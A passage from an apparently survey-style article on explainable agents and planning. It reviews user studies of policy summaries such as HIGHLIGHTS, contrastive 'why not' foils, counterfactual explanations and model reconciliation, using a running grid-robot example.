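The researchers then recruited 147 people for an experiment with the HIV simulator and the coloured grid. Each person saw one summary (12 states for HIV or 24 for the grid) and predicted the agent's action in nine new states. The table compares their accuracy with that of the simulated readers on the same nine states. Random guessing would score 25% for HIV and 20% for the grid.

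| Domain | Summary chosen for | Simulated imitating reader | Simulated goal-inferring reader | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | imitating reader | 67% | 33% | 45% |
| HIV | goal-inferring reader | 33% | 78% | 33% |
| Coloured grid | imitating reader | 78% | 22% | 38% |
| Coloured grid | goal-inferring reader | 11% | 100% | 37% |

In the HIV domain, people made significantly better predictions with the summary designed for readers who imitate. This agrees with their written accounts of how they reached them, in which 78% described comparing the new patient with similar ones in the summary and only one person described inferring an aim.

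On the coloured grid, the choice of summary made no difference. When explaining their reasoning, 27% of people described goal inference, 15% described imitation, and the rest gave answers too vague to classify. Those who described goal inference predicted 66% of the actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who described imitation, whichever summary they had seen. People's reasoning therefore affected their accuracy more than the choice of summary did, although people who are good at the task may just be more likely to notice that the agent has a goal.

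The HIV result is weaker support for matching than it looks. Across all the HIV states outside the summary, the simulated imitating reader scored 89% with the matching summary and 76% with the mismatched one. On the nine test states, it scored 67% and 33%, so testing on those states exaggerated the effect of a mismatch. The same may be true of the results for people. The experiment also used only one summary of each type per domain, and it showed the imitating reader's HIV summary as separate states but the other as short trajectories.

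People also paid attention to things that neither user model included. Some thought the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although the instructions said that it responded only to tile colours. In the HIV task, some compared the overall shapes of the biomarker bar charts. Lage and colleagues suspect that people imitate more in unfamiliar domains, and recommend involving users in choosing examples. That seems sensible, since people differed even within one domain, and a few pilot users would quickly reveal misunderstandings like the one about the centre of the screen.

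### Showing the states where the choice matters

Another approach makes no assumption about how people generalise. Dan Amir and Ofra Amir's HIGHLIGHTS algorithm, from 2018, shows the moments at which the agent's choice makes the most difference. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, give its measure of a state's importance, which is the gap between the agent's best and worst action values:

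I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a), over all actions a

The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and calculates the current state's importance, I(s), at every step. It keeps the k most important states, replacing the least important of them whenever it finds a more important one. With each state, it saves a clip of what happened just before and after. In the original experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games.

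On the grid, most states are about equally important, because a wrong move wastes at most two steps. Suppose there is a staircase at (4,3), and falling down it gives a reward of −100 and ends the trip. In (3,3), moving up has a value of −4 and moving right has a value of −100, so the gap is 96. Everywhere else on the robot's route, the gap is 1 or 2. HIGHLIGHTS would therefore pick the moment the robot passes the stairs.

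The most important states are often similar to each other, so the summary may contain five near-copies of one scene. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares each new state only with the most similar state already in the summary, and replaces that one if the new state is more important. This lets a less important scene stay in the summary if it differs from the others.

Both versions are seriously limited because they depend on the agent's own action values. If the robot has never learned that stairs are dangerous, its values for moving up and moving right from (3,3) will be close together, and the summary will probably leave out the clip, even though the owner of such a robot most needs to see it.

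In the original study, 88 people compared Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time and tried to pick the better player. They chose correctly more often after watching clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS than after watching clips taken at random or from the start of play, and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved the results further.

### Important states, likely states and heat maps

Huber and colleagues repeated the comparison with neural-network agents and also tested whether heat maps help. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One got the normal score, one got rewards only for eating power pills (which let Pac-Man eat ghosts for a while), and one got an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

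They had to change the measure of importance to the gap between the best and second-best action. Their agents had nine actions, some of which they hardly ever tried, so the value of the worst action could be arbitrarily low and meant little. The new measure favours states in which only one action is good over states in which one action is disastrous. In (3,3) on the grid, for example, the second-best move is to bump into the wall on the left, which wastes one step, so the gap is only 1 and the stairs no longer stand out.

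The experiment had 133 participants in four groups. Two groups watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The other two watched clips from random points in the game, so that common situations were more likely to appear. One group in each pair also saw a green heat map over the picture, marking the areas that contributed most to the agent's choice.

Participants watched each agent, described its strategy and named up to three objects that mattered most to it, gaining points for correct objects and losing points for wrong ones. Then they saw the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play on their behalf, earning a bonus if they picked the higher-scoring agent.

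| Clips | Heat map | Points for naming objects | Correct choices between agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely states | no | 1.50 | 54% |
| Important states | no | 2.50 | 70% |
| Likely states | yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important states | yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Without heat maps, people who saw important states did significantly better on both tasks than people who saw likely states, who chose between agents barely better than chance. With heat maps, people who saw important states were still better at naming the right objects, but no longer significantly better at choosing between agents.

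Heat maps made no significant difference to any score. Among people who saw important states, those with heat maps described the strategies somewhat better (2.13 points against 1.50), but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). Most participants did not mention the heat maps when they justified their answers, and some complained that the green areas were hard to follow in a moving video.

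This is good evidence that the choice of clips matters, at least in Pac-Man. It is only indirect evidence about how well people can predict an agent's actions, because participants didn't have to predict any.

### Ranking whole trajectories

HIGHLIGHTS scores single states, so its clips can begin and end in the middle of a manoeuvre. Clifford, Jay and colleagues (2025), in *Know your Trajectory*, score complete trajectories instead. They multiply the importance of each state by a measure of how close the agent is to its goal, and take the average over the trajectory:

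I(τ) = average of [max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)] × |V(s) / V(s_final)|

V(s) is the value of state s, and s_final is the goal state. The researchers tried the score on recordings from the whole of an agent's training, including good and bad attempts. In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, the five top-ranked trajectories had an average reward of 207 and took an average of 319 steps. The top five by the HIGHLIGHTS measure alone had an average reward of 117, and all ran to the time limit of 1,000 steps. In Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed arm, the top five under the two rankings took almost the same number of steps on average, 68.8 and 70.0.

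This shows that the score can find successful attempts, but an explainer could find those more easily by sorting the recordings by reward. The method also makes the agent look good, because it selects the best of the top-ranked trajectories. Clifford and colleagues acknowledge that the ranking adds little for a fully trained agent, whose trajectories are nearly all of the same quality. They did not test the method with users. For a reader trying to infer the agent's goal, whole trajectories should still work better than isolated clips, because they usually show the outcome.

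### Knowing when to take over

Some users need to know only when to intervene. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, consider a person who can take control from an agent for a fixed number of steps, with a penalty each time. The driver of a self-driving car, for example, has to accept the car's mistakes if they take over too rarely and gets little benefit from the car if they take over too often. A summary for this person should show where the agent performs badly.

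One proposal offers three ways to score a summary made up of an agent's trajectories. The first favours summaries that reduce uncertainty about the agent's action values, and the second favours summaries from which a program can estimate those values accurately. The third uses a classifier to model a reader who learns by imitation. The classifier is trained on the states and actions in the summary, and the score is the average log-probability it gives to the agent's actual actions in other states. There are too many possible sets of trajectories to try them all, so a genetic algorithm combines parts of good summaries and keeps the best results.

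Menkes and colleagues tested the third score with 160 people and a simulated car that had a deliberate flaw. The car drove well in three of four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it either only accelerated or only braked. Each participant watched five episodes from a summary with either a high or a low score. They then saw pairs of paused traffic scenes and chose the scene in each pair in which they would take over from the car. People who had seen the high-scoring summary were more likely to choose the scene in which the car was about to drive badly (p = 0.02).

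The study shows that some summaries are better than others for this purpose, but not that the score beats HIGHLIGHTS or random selection, because the researchers compared high-scoring summaries only with low-scoring ones. The score also gives every prediction error the same weight, whether or not a person would need to intervene. A score designed for takeovers should count the errors that lead to a wrong decision about taking control, which would require estimating how well the person drives.

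### Do striking moments mislead?

Someone shown five narrow escapes may conclude that the agent has them all the time. Menkes and colleagues saw a similar effect in a pilot study that asked people to identify the agent they had seen in a summary from among agents that drove differently. If the summary contained collisions, people tended to choose an agent that collided, regardless of its speed or how it changed lanes. Selecting clips by importance can also make the agent look better than it is. Sequeira and Gervasio argue that clips with the largest gaps in value represent the agent's best performance, so they also use other criteria to reveal its limitations.

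Huber and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to defend selecting important states. A summary that shows only typical, uninterrupted motorway driving gives people little idea of what the car will do when another vehicle pulls into its lane. Menkes and colleagues add that bad behaviour can be harmless in common situations, as when a car changes lanes for no reason on an empty road. The Pac-Man results support this defence, because people who watched likely states did worse at both tasks.

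But neither task in that experiment required people to judge how often anything happens, and the objection is strongest for those judgements. Important moments show more about what an agent can handle, while people learn more about what a normal day with it will be like from ordinary ones. An explainer can convey both by adding one or two ordinary clips and labelling the important ones with how often such situations occur. For example, if a clip of an emergency stop is labelled "about once in 400 trips", the viewer can see how the car brakes without expecting it to brake like that often.

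## How can a user test a plan by proposing an alternative?

In a summary, the explainer chooses what the user sees. A user who doubts a particular plan usually has their own question, and can ask it by proposing an alternative, called a foil, as in "Why turn right at the start instead of going straight up?"

Most questions about plans seem to ask why the plan is one way rather than another. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans for three scenarios and collected 168 questions, of which 151 (90%) had this form. The largest group, 75 questions, asked why the plan included a certain action at all. Another 35 asked why the agent took one action instead of another in a particular state.

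People often leave the foil, the alternative they have in mind, unsaid. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) cites the psychologist Hilton's point that every "why" question contains an implicit "rather than". An explainer that guesses the wrong foil gives a useless answer. Krarup and colleagues retell the story of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who said he robbed banks because "that's where the money is". This explains why Sutton chose banks over other targets, but not why he robbed anything. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) points out that naming the foil can also shorten the answer, because the explainer then has to address only one alternative.

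### A foil that fails, costs more or ties

Suppose the caretaker proposes three foils to the robot's eight-move plan:

- Go straight up. The first move takes the robot to (1,2), but the wall at (1,3) blocks the second. The foil fails, and the explainer can name the move and the obstacle.
- Use column 4 instead of column 3. The robot goes right three times, up four times and left three times. It reaches the goal, but in 10 moves instead of 8.
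- Go up first, then right twice, up three times and left twice. This is another of the nine shortest routes, so it is just as good.

When the robot's plan and the foil tie on the robot's objective, the correct explanation is that the choice between them was arbitrary. People expect a reason, so it is easy to give a wrong one. For example, an explainer could point out that the robot's plan has two turns and the foil has three, but the objective doesn't count turns, so that isn't why the robot took its route.

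A foil can also be better than the plan, because planners for large problems often produce plans that are good but not optimal. Krarup and colleagues' program works out the consequences of a foil by turning the user's question into a constraint, such as "use this action" or "do this before that", adding it to the planning problem and running the same planner again. It then displays the two plans side by side, with added, removed and rescheduled actions in different colours. The user can add more constraints and repeat the process, so they don't need to have a complete alternative in mind.

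The researchers tried this with 840 randomly generated questions, and the planner found a plan within the time limit for all but 86. On the harder problems, many of the new plans were better than the originals. In one problem about moving and stacking crates, replacing a single action cut the plan's duration from 256 to 171.

Clifford and colleagues found something similar when they simulated departures from an agent's recorded trajectories. In Acrobot, every departure from the trajectory that their score ranked highest took longer than the original, but several departures from the trajectory ranked highest by value gaps alone were shorter. They regard the shorter departures as a confusing explanation, but these may be more useful to someone testing the agent because they show where it could do better.

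The planner can also satisfy a constraint in a way the user didn't intend. If the caretaker asks why the route doesn't include (4,4), the planner can have the robot step from (3,4) into (4,4) and straight back. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the suggested action will serve any purpose in the new plan.

All these answers also depend on the agent's model of the task. If somebody has knocked down the wall at (1,3) but the robot's map still shows it, the explainer will report that going straight up fails. The caretaker learns why the robot avoids that route, but not that the route is now open.

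### Simulating a foil for a learned policy

An agent with a learned policy may have no planner to run again. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, instead turn the user's question into a second policy and compare what the two policies lead to. In their example, an agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method has four steps:

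1. Classifiers translate each state into concepts that the user knows, such as "next to a wall" or "in the forest". Others recognise outcomes, such as reaching the goal or falling into a trap, which the developer can mark as good or bad.
2. The explainer builds a foil policy by adding a bonus to the agent's action values: Q_f(s, a) = Q_t(s, a) + Q_I(s, a). Q_t contains the values the agent learned, and Q_I is the bonus for the actions the user asked about.
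3. The explainer runs both policies in a world model from the current state, taking the most probable result of each action.
4. It translates both rollouts into concepts and outcomes, removes whatever they have in common, and reports the rest.

The bonus shrinks with the distance d from the state the question is about, by a factor of e^(−(d/σ)²), where σ sets how far the bonus reaches. With σ = 2 on the grid, it keeps 78% of its strength one cell away, 37% two cells away and almost none six cells away. The foil policy therefore follows the user's suggestion at first and then returns to the agent's usual behaviour. This suits users' questions, which rarely specify what should happen after the part they care about.

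Suppose the grid robot has reached (3,1) and the caretaker asks why it doesn't go on to column 4. At (3,1), the Q-value is −6 for moving up and −8 for moving right, so the robot moves right with any bonus above 2. In column 4, moving up and moving left have equal Q-values without the bonus, so even a small bonus keeps the robot moving up. The simulated robot reaches the goal after 10 moves in total.

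Van der Waa and colleagues' formula for the bonus would not produce this result. It uses the difference between the two actions' immediate rewards, which is zero on the grid because every move has a reward of −1. The bonus has to make up the difference between the actions' Q-values instead.

The last step can also remove too much. Both rollouts reach the goal, so the explainer drops that outcome from its answer. It can report that the robot visits column 4, but not that this is slower, unless somebody has defined a concept such as "takes more than eight moves". The explainer also uses only the most probable results, so a foil with a 10% chance of falling down a staircase would look safe. Van der Waa and colleagues mention that the explainer could instead build a chain of all possible transitions, though this would be harder to summarise.

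In a survey, 82 people compared pairs of ready-made explanations. They preferred explanations that covered the agent's whole strategy and gave plenty of information. The survey did not test whether either kind helped them understand the agent.

A language model can make such tools easier to use. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that matches a user's question to a suitable explanation tool. The researchers tried the system on an agent controlling four water tanks. The user still has to specify the alternative actions or policy, and can't just describe the result they want.

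### Naming the condition that the foil breaks

A simulation can show that a user's alternative fails without showing why. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the plan may be to jump over a skull and fetch a key, while the user suggests walking left. Watching the character die doesn't tell the user which part of the situation made the move fail. In *Bridging the Gap*, Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues (2020) identify the missing precondition, a condition that must hold before an action can work. Their method requires a simulator or model in which to try out actions, but no access to the agent's reasoning.

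Their program starts with the user's concepts and eliminates those that can't be the missing precondition. Suppose the caretaker has supplied three concepts for the grid: "the cell above is free", "the robot is in column 3" and "the robot is in row 1". None of them holds in (1,2), where moving up fails, so any of them could be the missing precondition. The program tries moving up in other states nearby. It works in (1,1), which isn't in column 3, and in (3,2), which isn't in row 1. Only the first concept remains, so the program reports that the move failed because the cell above was not free. If the program eliminates every concept, the missing precondition is not among those the user supplied.

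If a foil works but costs too much, the program looks for concepts that set a minimum cost for the foil's actions. For example, it can report that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20. If the foil is at least as good as the plan, Sreedharan and colleagues suggest that the agent could switch to it.

They also warn that explanations built from the user's own concepts can easily feed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. For example, a program that had tried moving up only from column 3 could not rule out the caretaker's idea that the robot must be there to move up. To guard against this, the program calculates a probability for each explanation and offers only those above a threshold. For one foil in Montezuma's Revenge, the correct precondition had a probability of only 0.51. It held in most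 states anyway, so finding it wherever the action worked was weak evidence that the action required it.

In one study, 19 of 20 people preferred an explanation that named the precondition to a shorter one that named only the failing action. In another, people played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before pushing a box. The 23 people who were shown the missing precondition after a failed push finished in 44 seconds on average, while the 25 who were shown a heat map that included the switch took 134 seconds. This shows that the first group learned the rules of the game faster, but it doesn't show that they could predict an agent better.

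### Showing what would have changed the agent's choice

Some users mainly want to know how to get the behaviour they expected. *Interactive Explanations* (2021) describes a system for repairing a game-playing bot, in which users can ask "Why didn't you?" about an action the bot didn't take. The largest share of users (39%) found it most useful to learn what would have to change in the environment for the bot to take that action.

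Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation because it describes a situation that did not occur. Saulières notes that such explanations are under-represented in reinforcement learning. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied them only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) generate these situations with a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from the next state and the action that led to it. They added this model to a Dreamer agent and trained the model on the agent's experience in reverse order.

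Suppose the robot turns right at (1,2), but the user wanted it to go up to (1,3). Given the upward move and its result, the reverse model produces a picture of the situation before the move, which should show (1,2) with no wall above it. It can do this only if the training data included such a situation. The method also doesn't check that the policy would go up in the situation shown, although an explainer could check this by running the policy on it.

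Singh and colleagues tested the pictures with 70 people, who watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee from invented recipes. In each of four scenarios, somebody had changed the environment, and participants had to identify what was wrong by choosing one of four objects and one of four descriptions of what had happened to it. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots from it, and 37 participants also saw a generated picture next to each snapshot, showing what the robot would have needed to see to act correctly. The table gives the percentage who found the cause.

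| What had changed | With generated pictures | Without |
|---|---|---|
| A non-essential object was missing | 27% | 3% |
| An essential object was in a different place | 86% | 33% |
| Something blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| An essential object was missing | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The pictures improved accuracy significantly in every scenario without taking people more time. They also made the task feel easier and increased trust in the robot.

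However, the study's design favoured the generated pictures. The researchers had trained each agent in one unchanging environment so that it would fail when something moved. The pictures roughly showed the original environment, so participants could find the change by comparing them with the snapshots. An ordinary screenshot from training might have worked as well, but the control group had nothing to compare the snapshots with. Participants also didn't propose the foils. The researchers chose the moment when the robot left the best route, plus three random moments. Singh and colleagues hope that users will learn to steer an agent by rearranging its surroundings, but they did not test this.

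### Asking through menus and conversation

In a pilot study for *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), lay users struggled to formulate questions and asked only a narrow range of them. The researchers then compared a menu of standard questions with a chat interface that also suggested questions.

The task was to plan a parent's afternoon with 19 possible goals, each worth some points. There wasn't time for all of them, and the goals conflicted in 224 ways. Participants chose which goals the plan had to achieve, and a planner checked whether this was possible. The alternatives they proposed were goals rather than actions. For example, someone whose plan includes a child's sports match might ask how to find time to cook dinner, and learn that they would have to give up the match. In the chat version, a language model translated the question into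 a formal query and the result into ordinary language, but conventional algorithms worked out the conflicts.

The 66 people with the chat interface scored 20.8 out of 27 on average, and the 65 with the menu scored 20.5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Chat users asked half as many questions on average (11.4 against 22.8), but one chat question could check many goals at once, so their questions amounted to 41.7 queries. They also rated the explanations as more helpful. Among chat users, but not menu users, those who asked more questions tended to score higher, though this doesn't show that the questions caused the higher scores.

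The language model interpreted 91 of 100 sampled questions correctly. Participants saw which goals each plan achieved but not the plans themselves, so the study concerns how people explore which goals are compatible and provides no evidence about how well they understand a sequence of actions.

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) tests whether answers that address a foil, the alternative a user proposes, are better than complete ones. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent chooses among plans written by its developers, based on its goals and its beliefs about the situation. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A complete answer to "Why did you get your own card?" has six parts, including that a colleague was out of the office and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to coffee from a shop. If the user asks why it didn't borrow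 someone else's card, the answer needs only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it. Across 1,000 randomly generated agents, the typical length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly constant even as the complete answers grew beyond ten parts.

Winikoff analysed 104 responses about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each. Participants preferred the shorter, contrastive answers in two scenarios and complete answers in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. People given contrastive answers trusted the agents about half a point more on a five-point scale than people given complete answers. But neither group trusted the agents significantly more than people given no explanation. In two scenarios, people given complete answers were less confident that the agent had acted correctly than people given no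 explanation.

Winikoff suspects that some foils did not match what participants were wondering about. One answer explained why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Participants had not chosen this foil, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who ask their own questions. It also measured only participants' opinions, so it does not show whether they understood the agents. The trust results are somewhat uncertain because Winikoff excluded 27 people who gave inconsistent answers to different questions about trust.

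### Do people choose informative tests?

In *Evaluating the Role of Interactivity on Improving Transparency in Autonomous Agents*, Qian and Unhelkar (2022) let people choose their own tests. Their 24 participants each learned about three simulated robots, which did rescue work, navigated a room and sorted waste. Participants could see what each robot would do in 25 states. For one robot, an algorithm by Huang and colleagues picked all the examples. For another, participants set up situations and asked what the robot would do. For the third, they could combine their own queries with examples picked by a different algorithm. Participants then predicted each robot's action in 20 new states.

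For the waste-sorting robot, people who combined their own queries with the algorithm's examples predicted 90% of the actions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw only the algorithm's examples. But each of these figures comes from only eight people, and the differences across all three robots were not significant (p = 0.17). People who used only their own queries did about as well as those who had both, so they evidently found useful examples themselves. Three-quarters of the participants wanted both kinds of example. One wrote that the algorithm's examples alone would be easy to run through without paying attention.

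*ASQ-IT* (2023) describes a tool that lets users test their ideas about an agent by searching for video clips in which specified events happen. Participants had to work out what triggered a change in the agent's behaviour. Six of the eight who used the tool revised their first idea, and four of those six improved their answer. Only one person who watched clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS revised their idea. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), an extended account of the study, reports that most of the HIGHLIGHTS group said it was hard to confirm or refute an idea with clips they had not selected.

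Users of the search tool typically looked for clips containing the trigger they suspected, then watched whether the behaviour changed. This can prove an idea wrong, since the trigger may appear without any effect, but it cannot reveal a second trigger, which would show up only in clips where the behaviour changes without the suspected one. Users asked for a "not in" option, which would make it easier to search for such clips. One participant who had found only part of the answer became more confident in it after searching.

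The same problem can arise with foils. Suppose the caretaker believes that the robot likes to follow a painted strip up column 3. They ask why it doesn't use column 4 and learn that column 4 is worse. They would get the same answer if the robot only minimised its moves, so the answer doesn't show that it likes the strip. Asking why it doesn't go up first is a better test, because that route joins column 3 one cell later. A robot that values the strip would rate that route as worse. The grid robot rates it as equal, which proves the caretaker wrong.

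An explainer with information about the caretaker's beliefs could suggest this question. Users might well accept it, since participants in the study by Fouilhé and colleagues picked 62% of their chat questions from those the program offered.

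## How can an explanation correct a user's wrong assumptions about the agent?

An answer about a foil deals with one alternative at a time. If an out-of-date map of the building leads the caretaker to ask why the robot doesn't go straight up, they will soon ask about other routes that don't exist. Correcting the map would answer all of these questions at once.

A plan can be the best one and still look wrong, because people judge it by what they believe about the task. Suppose the caretaker doesn't know about the walls at (1,3) and (2,3), or about a wet floor at (5,5) that would slow the robot down. They expect the robot to go straight up to the goal in four moves, but it sets off to the right and takes eight.

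*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* introduced model reconciliation in 2017 for cases where the user has wrong assumptions about the agent. The researchers objected that earlier planners had explained their plans in a "soliloquy", using only the planner's own model. That can help an expert debugging the planner, but not someone with a different idea of the task.

### Two models of one task

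Let M_A be the agent's model of the task, and M_U the model that the explainer assumes the user has. Each is a list of facts about the starting state, the goal, and what every action requires, changes and costs. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π in model M, or infinity if π doesn't work in M. C*(M) is the lowest cost of any plan in M.

The agent's plan π is optimal in its own model, so C(π, M_A) = C*(M_A), but it may not be optimal in the user's. Let D be the set of differences, meaning the facts that appear in only one of the two lists. The explainer chooses some of these differences, E, and tells the user about them. The explanation is complete if the plan is optimal in the updated user model:

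C(π, M_U + E) = C*(M_U + E), where E ⊆ D

Each item in E either adds a fact from the agent's model or removes a belief that the agent's model contradicts. The explainer therefore can't invent facts, but it will pass on any mistakes in the agent's model.

### The fewest facts that justify the plan

The caretaker's model differs from the robot's in three facts, so there are 2³ = 8 possible explanations, including saying nothing. The table gives the length of the shortest route in the caretaker's model after each one.

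| What the caretaker learns | Shortest route they then expect |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 moves |
| Wet floor | 4 moves |
| Wall at (2,3) | 4 moves |
| Wall at (1,3) | 6 moves |
| Wall at (2,3), wet floor | 4 moves |
| Wall at (1,3), wet floor | 6 moves |
| Both walls | 8 moves |
| Both walls, wet floor | 8 moves |

The robot's eight-move plan looks optimal only in the last two cases. A minimally complete explanation is a complete explanation with the fewest possible facts, which here are the two walls. It leaves out the wet floor because no shortest route passes through (5,5), whatever the caretaker believes about the walls.

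To find such an explanation, a program starts from the user's model and changes one fact at a time, trying smaller sets of changes before larger ones. For each modified model, it runs a planner to find the best plan, and it stops as soon as the agent's plan is just as good. To save time, it first tries changes to facts about actions in the agent's plan or in the plan the user expects.

The explanations are often short. In a planetary rover domain, the researchers gave the user's model ten errors, and correcting one or two of them was enough. In a delivery domain with five errors, however, the explanation had to correct four or all five. The search can also be slow, because each additional difference between the user's model and the agent's doubles the number of possible models. In one block-stacking problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours with ten. The researchers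 tried replacing the planner's optimality test with quicker checks, but in two delivery problems the resulting explanation gave three facts when a complete one needed five. A user who heard only those three could still have found a plan that looked better than the agent's.

### Explanations that hold up when the user learns more

A minimally complete explanation can stop justifying the plan when the user learns something new. The 2017 paper's example is a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also makes it crouch. The user knows none of this, so when the robot plans to pick up a block, tuck in its arm, move and put the block down, the tucking looks unnecessary. The shortest explanation is that moving requires a tucked arm. But if the user later learns that moving also requires crouching, and still doesn't know that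 tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch, they will think the plan is missing a step.

A minimally monotonic explanation is the smallest complete explanation that stays complete whatever else the user learns about how the agent differs from their assumptions. For the Fetch robot, one such explanation could be that moving requires crouching and that tucking in the arm makes the robot crouch. Another could be that moving requires a tucked arm and that tucking it makes the robot crouch.

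The search for this explanation starts from the agent's model and looks for the largest set of facts that the explainer can safely leave out. If leaving out a set makes the plan look wrong, the explainer can skip every larger set that contains it. On the grid, the explainer can leave out the wet floor but neither wall, so it has to examine only four of the eight models. The explanation is again the two walls.

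This search is usually slower than the search for a minimally complete explanation. In the rover problems, it took between 34 minutes and just over an hour, compared with under two minutes. The extra time seems worthwhile if the same person will work with the robot for months and keep learning about it, but not for a single trip.

### What people offer and what they accept

The same group tested these ideas on people in an empirical follow-up, also called *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. In its scenario, a robot searches a damaged building while a human commander outside has only an old map. Rubble has blocked some of the paths on the map, and new paths have opened.

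In one experiment, 22 people took the robot's role and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on the commander's map. The 12 participants who could mark as much as they liked mostly marked every difference. The other 10, who were told to use as little information as possible, mostly produced minimally complete explanations. People evidently don't trim their explanations unless they have a reason to, at least when the maps are small and there is no time limit. The researchers had shown everyone how to mark corrections, so we can't tell from the experiment whether people would explain plans this way without prompting. Many participants also added written notes, and some compared the plan's cost with that of other routes.

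In another experiment, 27 people took the commander's role. They saw the robot's route drawn on their outdated map and decided whether it was the best route or only one that worked. A correct answer earned 50 points and a wrong one lost 20. Participants could also skip the map or give up 5 points for an explanation. The explanations listed either all the differences, a minimal complete set, or only enough to show that the route was possible. Most people who asked for an explanation judged the route correctly, and they usually noticed when an explanation showed only that the route would work. However, the researchers reported accuracy only for people who had asked, so it is unclear how much the explanations improved accuracy.

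People's requests for explanations didn't always match the theory's predictions. When the robot's route was worse than the best one on their own map, they asked for an explanation only about 60% of the time. When the route was already the best one on their map, they still asked about a third of the time. The scoring partly explains these unnecessary requests. A right answer was worth 70 points more than a wrong one, so asking raised a person's expected score if the explanation increased their chance of being right by more than about 7 percentage points.

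Both results suggest that people can't easily tell whether a route is optimal, even when they can see the map. This is a problem for minimally complete explanations, which assume that the user can plan as well as the agent once they have the missing facts. A user who is told about both walls still has to work out that no route shorter than eight moves remains. An explainer could add that conclusion, or list the shorter routes that the walls rule out.

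Explanations of the same length may not be equally useful. The 2020 survey by Chakraborti and colleagues cites evidence that people value some corrections more than others, even when they justify the plan equally well.

### Finding the detail that makes the difference

Someone who knows all the facts may still wonder which of them makes an alternative worse. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues studied whether people answer this question using abstraction, which means simplifying a task by removing one of its details. Suppose a delivery plan uses one truck because another is too heavy for a bridge. Without the weight limit, both trucks would take equally long, so the limit is a cause of the difference.

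They measure how well a detail explains the difference in cost between two plans, and how much its removal would change the original plan:

convergence = 1 − (difference after removing the detail) / (difference before)

perturbation = (change in the cost of the original plan) / (its cost before)

Removing the weight limit makes the two plans equally good and leaves the original unchanged, so convergence is 1 and perturbation is 0.

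Twenty people each answered eight questions about four tasks, such as why a delivery takes longer with an unrefrigerated truck. Of the 160 answers, 123 gave a cause, and the rest only described how the plans differed. The researchers found at least one abstraction in 94% of the answers. This figure is less impressive than it seems because they counted as an abstraction almost any feature of the task that a participant mentioned, including "longer travel time".

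Of the 265 abstractions, 159 removed the whole difference in cost, and 127 of these left the cost of the original plan unchanged. Another 48 made no difference. In a task about a satellite, for example, several people blamed the time needed to switch on a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing something else. People can therefore misunderstand why one plan is worse even when they have a full description of the task.

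Krarup and colleagues recommend that automatic explainers look for details with a convergence of 1 and a perturbation of 0. On the grid, this rule would exclude the obvious answer to some questions. If the caretaker asks why the robot doesn't use column 2, the reason is the wall at (2,3). But without that wall, the robot would switch to column 2 and need six moves instead of eight, so the perturbation is 0.25. It is better to prefer explanations with low perturbation than to require a perturbation of 0.

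### Guessing what the user believes

In the rescue experiments, the researchers knew which map each participant had. An explainer normally has to guess the user's model, and if it guesses wrong, it may explain things the user already knows and omit what they don't.

An explainer that is unsure what the user believes can allow for several possible user models. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes "conformant" explanations, which work for all of them. For example, if the explainer isn't sure whether the caretaker knows about the wall at (1,3), it can mention both walls. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) instead proposes a dialogue in which the robot learns about the person's model from their responses. *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019) replaces the explicit user model with a simple trained predictor of how each possible explanation will change what people expect.

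A user's question can also reveal what they believe. Someone who asks "Why can you not grasp the apple?" presumably thinks that the robot has seen an apple and can pick it up. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (Besch, Mai and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a robot arm on a wheelchair. A language model identifies the object and the action in the question. It then checks whether the robot knows that kind of object, whether the action is already possible, whether the robot has located the object, and whether the action has an unmet precondition. The explanation is the first mismatch it finds.

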